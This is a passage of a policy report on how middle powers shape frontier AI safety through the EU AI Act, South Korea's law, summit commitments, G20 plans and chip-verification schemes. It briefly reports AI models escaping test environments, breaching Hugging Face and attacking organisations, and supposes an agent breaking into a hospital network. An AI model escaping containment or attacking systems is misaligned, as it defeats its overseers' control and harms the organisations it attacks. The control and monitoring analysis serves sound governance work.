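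Many of the provisions would give a government little information about a model. Ninety of the 136 on evaluation allow or expect organisations to assess themselves, and fewer than a quarter of those on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Only two provisions call for testing how much a model adds to what its user could already do, which is probably the most useful test for biological weapons risk. Prohibitions target uses nearly four times as often as capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait until someone misuses a model before they can enforce them.

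Schwab and colleagues studied the texts of rules rather than conduct under them, and they acknowledge that rules that look weak can still have force. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". They also built their categories partly from the EU's AI law, so it isn't surprising that EU rules cover those categories best.

The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the main text identifies such a requirement in South Korea's law.

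### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users or markets. Its main safety duties cover "high-performance" AI, which means systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to Cooley (2026), a law firm, operators of these systems may have to:

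- keep a risk management plan for the system's whole life cycle;
- take measures to protect users;
- report the results to the science ministry.

A draft safety notice that Baker Botts, another law firm, summarises adds details on assessing risks and managing incidents.

These duties may not apply to anyone yet. When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is surprising because outside estimates had already put xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, above 10^26 operations. This may be because compute isn't the only criterion. The others include state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency.

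A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million Korean users. The large frontier developers easily pass at least one. The ministry can send orders to this representative, which is useful even if the penalties are weak.

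The penalties in South Korea's AI law are very weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. Asia News Network reports that officials will fine a company only if it ignores an order to correct its conduct, although a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim suggests that failing to notify users about AI can lead directly to a fine. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that advises businesses on the law, reports a one-year grace period on penalties. If that is right, no company will pay a fine before late January 2027. The government may extend the grace period, according to a news story reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

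IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the framework "largely an empty shell" that protects companies from any meaningful burden. But the law establishes duties that parliament could later back with larger fines. South Korea has a stronger regulator for personal data. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app there after the privacy commission raised concerns, and it restored them in April after revising its privacy policy.

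### France's bargaining over the EU AI Act

France has written few rules of its own for general-purpose AI. Its influence depends on the EU AI Act, which it helped negotiate. Only the European Commission can enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models.

In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding requirements and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would have followed codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, which is above the 35% that governments must exceed to block a law. But at least four governments must vote against it, so they needed one more.

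In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on a compromise that kept binding duties for every general-purpose model and reserved the heaviest for those with "systemic risk". The compromise presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Germany and Italy accepted it, and France dropped its objections in February 2024.

Membership in a powerful regulatory bloc can give a government considerable influence over AI rules, but France used its influence mainly to seek lighter obligations.

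### The Code of Practice and who signed

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them adversarially, reduce the risks they pose, secure them and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Independent experts drafted it. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal chaired one of the groups behind its safety and security chapter, so Canada's investment in talent contributed to a European rule.

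A company that signs the chapter agrees to do the following:

1. Write a framework that sets out which risks it would accept and what it would do if a model exceeded them.
2. Assess each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. Hold back a model whose risks it judges unacceptable.
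4. Send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining these judgements when it releases the model.
5. Report serious incidents within between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The chapter expects companies to use independent evaluators but allows exceptions, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that the EU does not require outside testing. Companies also set their own limits on acceptable risk in step 1. The AI Office can challenge a weak limit, but it starts from the company's judgement.

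By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the first list.

Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Signing the code doesn't guarantee safety from prosecution. Schwab and colleagues explain that companies may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption in their favour, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to make the code binding on everyone.

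### The first enforcement test

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict sales and impose fines. Accidents that summer gave it its first opportunity to use these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

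Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews by way of Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to the providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape, as well as outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

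On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both accidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the accidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Companies often test their most capable models with the safeguards off before release. If the exemption covers everything that goes wrong at that stage, the Act will not apply to some of the most dangerous work a developer does.

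### What OpenAI changed after Tumbler Ridge

Canada has no equivalent law. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue for the worst offences. The bill was still in committee when it died in January 2025, after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued.

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier because of alarming conversations, but had not told the police. According to *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), the company had concluded that the account did not show an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

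The AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February, and ministers were disappointed by the meeting. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said that if changes were "not forthcoming very quickly", the government would make them itself. The Logic reports that ministers had two planned bills in mind, on privacy and online harms.

OpenAI announced changes two days later. Solomon asked for more on 4 March in a meeting with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

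| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| New criteria for telling police about a user, under which OpenAI would now report the shooter | OpenAI's letter to Solomon |
| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI's announcement |
| A direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police | Solomon, who says Altman agreed |
| Referring distressed users to local support services | Solomon, who says Altman agreed |
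| Reviewing old cases under the new criteria | Solomon, who says Altman confirmed it; OpenAI did not specifically do so |
| Access to OpenAI's "protocols" for Canada's safety institute | Solomon, in April |

(The letter is described in BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, the returning users in Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge*, and the March requests in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* has the company's reply about old cases, and Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* reports the institute's access.)

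No law appears to have compelled any of this. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, describes a gap in the rules on what AI companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. The ministers could instead rely on the threat of legislation, public grief and the company's wish to be seen to respond.

The timing suggests that the ministers had some influence, since they saw no substantial new measures on Tuesday and OpenAI announced several on Thursday. But OpenAI wrote in its letter that it had already changed its police referral rules over the previous months. The full package fits best at level 3 of the influence scale, though the public outcry deserves some of the credit and some of the changes may predate the ministers' demands. The safety institute's access is level 2, although access to a company's protocols is much less than access to an unreleased model.

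The change may have drawbacks. Geist argues for more transparency instead of more police reporting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI has ten million Canadian users and ten of them are planning an attack. If its system catches eight of the ten but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people to find those eight. Human reviewers can remove many of the mistakes, but ministers who demand more referrals should also ask how many are wrong.

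### Britain's cyber security bill

Britain has no law that requires a frontier developer to test a model or show it to AISI. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but by October 2026 its government had turned to a bill on another subject.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill protects essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October that ministers were "considering" how to strengthen the bill, for instance by having companies identify and report near misses (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). His statement was more cautious than the reports of tighter rules that Butcher had relayed.

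A week later the government tabled an amendment. Its purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. The government would set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. In Smith's view, if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing, wherever it was based.

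These accounts are compatible, since a government can take a broad power and promise to use it narrowly. If Smith is right about the power, Britain could eventually require some of the cooperation that AISI now has to request. But the clause alone would not give testers access to any models. Ministers would first have to write the detailed rules, and might then have to enforce them against a company that the US government had asked not to cooperate.

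### How much a fine deters

The largest possible fines differ enormously. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum would be

0.03 × $68 billion ≈ $2 billion

That is about 100,000 times the Korean maximum.

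| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | $20,300 | Less than 10 seconds |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| EU AI Act | About $2 billion | 11 days |

In the bargaining model, a company gives in if the chance of punishment, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of complying. If extra testing cost $50 million, it would be worthwhile for a company that saw more than a 2.5% chance of paying the EU's maximum fine. If complying also meant a delay that cost $500 million, the chance would have to be about 25%. The Korean fine is too small to justify either expense, even if the company were certain to pay it.

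The comparison somewhat overstates the EU's power. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and that maximum depends on the previous year's turnover. If a company had grown tenfold since then, its maximum fine would be a tenth of what its current turnover would imply. But the Commission can also restrict sales. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from Europe (an invented share), a two-month ban would cost it about $2.3 billion in sales, more than the maximum fine.

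Small fines still matter to companies that don't want to be found breaking the law, especially those that sell to banks and governments. But companies that care about their reputations would probably have met many of the duties anyway.

### European rules or Californian ones?

It is hard to tell how much foreign rules have changed developers' behavior. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. Most of these developers have their headquarters in California, so they could not escape the law by leaving a foreign market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published their first frameworks by mid-2024, before either California or the EU required them.

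The two laws differ enough that a developer's practices can show which one influenced them. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others (2026), which found that California's categories of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct European counterpart. A developer that reorganised its tests around the EU's definition of systemic risk would therefore show European influence.

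The replies to the AI Office's requests are the best evidence so far. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered what they were willing to share, so anything further they disclosed was probably due to European law. The replies are secret, but this looks like a level 2 result. No developer appears to have said publicly that it changed a frontier model because of the AI Act or the Korean law.

Europe's privacy law has achieved more. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. The case arguably reaches level 4, because OpenAI had denied breaking the law. But it concerned privacy and children, not the dangers that frontier testers look for.

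### Withdrawal and American retaliation

Developers can respond to a rule by delaying or withholding releases where it applies. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and that the figure for Britain was 7%. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation.

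Smith cites the British figure as a warning about the cyber bill. But the study found that data protection was the main regulatory obstacle, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. In the first five months of 2026, the companies didn't delay or withhold any public release in either market. The data end before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so the AI Act could still prove a deterrent.

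A company that leaves a large market also gives its rivals an opening, if at least one of them is willing to comply. This protects the EU better than South Korea, whose market is much smaller. But withdrawal would do little for safety. Europeans would lose a useful model, and criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack them.

US retaliation may be the greater danger, particularly for a country acting alone. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada cancelled the tax within days. The EU has been harder to intimidate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, but the Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion in September.

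That was an antitrust case, and safety rules might provoke a different reaction. Leicht argues that rules from abroad can no longer constrain American developers. A government can reduce the risk of retaliation by asking for things that California also requires or that the companies have already promised, since Washington would find it harder to call these an attack on American business. It can also ask for information before it threatens a fine. A request for documents gives Washington less reason to retaliate than a $2 billion penalty would, and both companies have already replied to such a request.

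## Summits, shared scientific reports and neutral mediation

A government that makes its own rules for American developers may have to face Washington alone. Diplomacy can spread that risk by getting many governments or companies to make the same promise at once. The most encouraging precedent for middle powers is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which Canada led the effort to create without the United States, Russia or China.

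### Canada and the landmine ban

By 1996 UN talks on landmines had produced only weak restrictions, because any participating state could block a ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a treaty banning the mines. Austria drafted the text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States withdrew after failing to get an exception for mines in Korea. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

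The treaty mainly changed the behavior of its members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but it also influenced some outsiders. The United States refused to sign, yet it has not produced anti-personnel mines since 1997, and the open international trade in them has almost stopped. Campaigners also persuaded some American companies. In 1997 Human Rights Watch identified 47 that had made mine components, and 17 of them, including Motorola, agreed to stop.

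Canada can't take credit for all of this, since Congress had already halted American mine exports in 1992. The restraint is also fragile. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, the United States approved supplying them to Ukraine in 2024, and five European members that border Russia have left the treaty since December 2025.

Parts of Canada's method would suit AI: a fixed deadline, a forum where nobody has a veto, and campaigners who can embarrass companies. The bigger difficulty is that the United States and China would have to change. An AI treaty without them would cover less than a fifth of the world's compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, and most of its members would be renouncing something they couldn't build anyway. By contrast, about 50 countries had made landmines and most of them have stopped, so the signatories of the landmine treaty had factories to close. Many officers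 also thought they could do without landmines, which were cheap and old, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it can do without AI.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Diplomats working on AI have therefore often dealt directly with the companies. In May 2024 South Korea and Britain hosted a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu AI, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more, including Nvidia, joined later.

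Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would:

1. assess the severe risks of a model throughout its development and use;
2. set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable;
3. keep the risk below those thresholds;
4. respond if it couldn't, which in the extreme case meant not developing or releasing the model at all.

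The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in it.

By December 2025 the evaluator METR counted twelve published frameworks.

| When | Who published a framework |
|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Later in 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| February 2025, around the Paris deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) |
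| Also in 2025 | Nvidia |

The three developers that matter most didn't need the Seoul summit to prompt their safety frameworks. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind four days before the summit. METR had itself promoted the idea. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), 15 companies had also made voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023, but these covered things like outside testing and security and didn't require thresholds. Britain may deserve some credit, because it had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the earlier Bletchley summit.

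For the others, the deadline seems to have worked. Six frameworks appeared in a single month, which was probably not a coincidence, and xAI posted its draft on the day the Paris summit opened. This timing is good evidence of a level 2 result on the influence scale. For a company that had never set thresholds, writing some down could be the start of a level 3 result. Samsung and Mistral, the national champions of the countries that hosted the Seoul and Paris summits, were among the companies missing from METR's list.

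The published frameworks were often thin. In 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Hardly any company had quantified the risk it would accept or said which capabilities would make it pause development.

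It is also hard to show that a company has broken its commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of safety tests, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, and the summit appointed no one to judge compliance.

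The promise to stop has since weakened. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to hold back models it couldn't make safe enough, reasoning that a pause by one company would achieve little if the others carried on. This is a predictable weakness of promises that each company makes separately. A joint promise to stop if the others also stopped would have been stronger, but someone would have had to check that every company had stopped.

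Safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because California's law and the EU's code of practice now call for them. The Seoul summit may have made both easier to adopt, since most of the companies had already produced the document that the drafters were asking for.

### How safety slipped down the agenda

The summits themselves moved on to other subjects.

| Summit | Emphasis | Main result |
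|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers of frontier models | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU sign a declaration on the risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | The companies' commitments, and a plan for the network of safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, public benefit and sustainability | Some 60 countries sign a statement; the United States and Britain refuse |
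| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and access to AI | Almost 90 countries and organisations endorse a declaration; companies promise to share usage data and test models in more languages |
| Geneva, 2027 | Not yet settled | Switzerland is to host |

The companies' frameworks were due at the Paris summit, but the governments there only noted the Seoul commitments and gave nobody the job of checking them. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In New Delhi, the United States endorsed the declaration, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

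The change came partly from Washington, where a new president had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit. But the hosts set the agenda and had their own priorities. France announced €109 billion of investment in AI at its summit. India spoke for countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it, a reasonable concern for a country with no frontier developer. A summit that nearly everyone can endorse is useful for diplomacy, but it can require very little of anyone. The two promises made in New Delhi were modest enough to place little burden on companies, and the one on languages might at least improve tests like those Singapore's institute has led.

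### How experts wrote two shared documents

The Bletchley summit also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs it, AISI provides the secretariat, and about 100 experts contribute. The writers summarise published research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but they don't recommend policies. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD comments on the drafts, as do outside reviewers, including people at frontier developers. Bengio and the writers have the final say. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The United States supported the first edition but not the second.

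In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and leading Chinese universities. They debated a draft in person and then revised it. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, lists research priorities in three areas: assessing a system's risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them once they are in use. It also identifies problems that rivals could work on together, because solving them would make everyone safer without giving anyone an advantage. Astralis Foundation cites the meeting as one of the ways middle powers have already made the path to advanced AI safer.

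No developer has said publicly that it changed a threshold or began a project because of the International AI Safety Report or the research agenda, and no major AI law ties a duty to either. The clearest link is in California, where an expert group appointed by the governor drew on the report in its 2025 recommendations, and the text of Senate Bill 53 cites the group's work. In Europe, the link is Bengio, who chaired both the report and one of the groups that wrote the code of practice.

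Reports like these may matter most when officials need to agree on the facts quickly. A Kenyan or Polish minister who wants to know whether AI models help people make pathogens can read a summary that no company wrote. This is useful, but the influence scale doesn't count it.

### Do Washington and Beijing need a host?

Switzerland and Singapore also hope to be useful by giving American and Chinese officials a neutral place to meet. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. But when they returned to the subject in September 2026, they met without a third country as host. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York.

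*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. By the end of that week President Xi had visited Washington, and the two countries had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Britain's AISI specialises in pre-deployment testing, but the two countries were planning to discuss it without Britain.

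The dialogue is still fragile. A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither side had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts by phone. They also note that the plan gives companies no role, although a company would probably be the first to know about an incident.

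Middle powers may find a niche in filling those gaps. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the developer might classify this as a containment failure, while Beijing might see it as an attack. Officials from both countries could agree beforehand on what evidence would distinguish the two. A neutral laboratory could draft the criteria and run the exercises, so that neither side would have to accept the other's definitions.

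Middle powers can also host unofficial meetings. R. David Edelman, interviewed on the podcast *The Beijing Brief*, has spent seven years in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security (Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026)). Such talks let former officials and scientists try out ideas that a government would not yet want to endorse. Their effects are very hard to trace, and a host can take credit for convening the talks but for little of what participants say.

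Middle powers might also find it hardest to stay neutral when their neutrality would be most useful. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) suggests that a middle power will have to choose a patron if both superpowers treat AI mainly as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, but can deal with both if they treat AI mainly as something to sell. An agreement to limit AI would matter more in the first case, but fewer countries would be able to oversee it impartially.

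### What an inspector would have to know

Refereeing would be much more demanding than hosting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed schemes. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

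A little arithmetic shows why the limit on chips has to be so low. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a hidden training run takes

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month |

A violator with 16 chips would need years to reach the banned level, but one with 1,000 chips would need only a month. Inspectors must therefore be able to find a cluster that would fit in one large room. Scher and colleagues propose looking for such clusters using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

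Middle powers could help check declared chip numbers against sales records. Leading AI processors need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and most of the companies that sell it are South Korean. If a chip designer declares a million processors with eight stacks each, the memory makers should have sold it about eight million stacks, and a large surplus would need explaining.

Inspectors need to find the chips and also know what they are doing. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its owner secretly diverts 1% of them to a banned run. Inspectors who check n chips at random will miss all the diverted ones with probability 0.99^n, so 300 checks would give them about a 95% chance of catching the owner.

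In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a log of the whole run, and they would repeat a short stretch of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. The inspectors would need to understand chip design, security and large-scale training, and someone would have to stop the chips' owner from tampering with the recorder. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant mechanisms are ready.

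Developers would worry that inspectors might steal their methods. Britain and Norway faced a similar problem from 2007, when they studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country was dismantling a warhead. They developed a device that measured the radioactive material inside a container but showed the inspector only a green or red light. Sweden offers an even better precedent for a niche. In 1976 it helped start an international group of scientists who worked out how to detect secret nuclear tests with seismometers. Twenty years later, governments adopted the test ban treaty that uses this kind of monitoring.

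No government has announced anything comparable for AI chips. Astralis Foundation lists neutral verification of agreements among the roles open to middle powers, and a few million dollars from the foundation could pay for useful prototypes. AISI has strong technical staff, but they mostly test models, and China would have reason to distrust inspectors from one of the United States' closest intelligence partners. Switzerland is easier to trust, and its Spiez Laboratory already analyses samples for the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, but the laboratory would have to hire a very different kind of specialist.

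Even a perfect inspectorate might have only a supporting role. Scher and colleagues would put a council of the United States and China in charge and let each country verify the other independently, because neither would rely on a third country's word for its security. A neutral inspector could still settle disputes or visit sites that one side would not open to the other. Tools built before anyone asks for them may never be used, but the seismologists' experience suggests that they can prove useful, even after a long wait.

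### Britain's G20 plan and the Washington accord

Britain is making the next large attempt to use a chairmanship to establish safety standards. On 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham pitched Britain as an honest broker.

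A week later Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, all of which had also joined the Seoul commitments. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company should have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems;
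2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sees it as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. Nothing suggests it was a reply to Burnham. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

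Burnham gave details of the British plan in evidence to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The AI Security Institute had just written to warn that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing how uncertain this was. Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript published by committee member Liam Byrne (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

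| | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Manchester Compact (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | 20 companies | Six companies | G20 governments |
| Outside checks | Companies explain what part outsiders play | An independent auditor or evaluator | Independent experts, perhaps inside the companies |
| Who receives the findings | Mostly the public | A committee of the company's board | Governments and the public |
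| When to stop | When a company can't keep risks below its own thresholds | Not among the four layers | Not yet specified |

The British and American texts are closer than the politics around them suggests. The six companies have already accepted an outside auditor, which is most of what Burnham's third principle calls for, although Butcher expected the two governments to clash. The main difference is who sees the auditor's report. Britain could ask the companies to send a copy to AISI. In the bargaining model, this would be a small concession for the companies, and Washington would find it harder to attack than a new rule. But Britain might not get a copy easily. Byrne complained at the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an evaluator wrote about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

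AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The details will be more informative than the principles, which almost anyone could support. "Report incidents rapidly", for example, requires little until someone defines an incident and sets a deadline.

The timetable is slow for a danger Burnham described as urgent. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants agreement at the summit in November 2027 and would rather settle common principles before writing its own AI bill. Burnham conceded that governments might have to begin sooner. Putting the international deal first also means Britain will negotiate without a law showing what it is asking others to accept, and with little to fall back on if the talks fail.

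Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. The G20 includes both, so it is a better forum than the Ottawa process for reaching them. It also works by consensus, so either can block the text. Axworthy avoided that problem by leaving the consensus forum and finishing the landmine treaty with the states that were willing. If the G20 talks stall, Burnham could do the same with other middle powers and might get a stricter agreement, but the United States and China, which have authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading Chinese developers, would be free to ignore it.

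## Coalitions that pool several niches

The United States and China would find an agreement among middle powers harder to ignore if its members pooled what they control instead of only signing it. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, the European Union has a large market, and Britain has an experienced testing laboratory. None of them could safely confront the United States alone, but each could probably get something from it by deserting the others.

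### What pooling adds

Pooling niches closes off substitutes. If the Dutch government held up ASML's DUV machines, some chipmakers could turn to Nikon. If Japan held up Nikon's machines too, those chipmakers would have almost no other supplier.

Retaliation is also easier to bear when several countries share it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member would gain 10 by carrying out a threat and lose 2 in sales, and that Washington would respond with tariffs costing it 30. Alone, it would lose 32 to gain 10, so nobody would believe the threat. If six members split the 30 equally, the one making the threat would lose 7 to gain 10. The other five would each lose 5, so they would have to want the concession too. Because Washington can punish one country and leave the rest alone, the members would also need a way to share the loss, such as buying the goods that Americans had stopped buying.

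A joint market makes it harder for a developer to avoid a rule by withdrawing. A company could do without South Korean customers for a while, but it could hardly do without customers in the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all at once. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, says that Canada and the EU together have more than twice the population of the United States and an economy of similar size (Fortune, 2026).

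Members can also combine skills. The Dutch could delay shipment of a chipmaking machine, but they would struggle to tell whether a developer had really fixed a flaw. British testers, who can't delay anything themselves, could tell them.

### The temptation to make a separate deal

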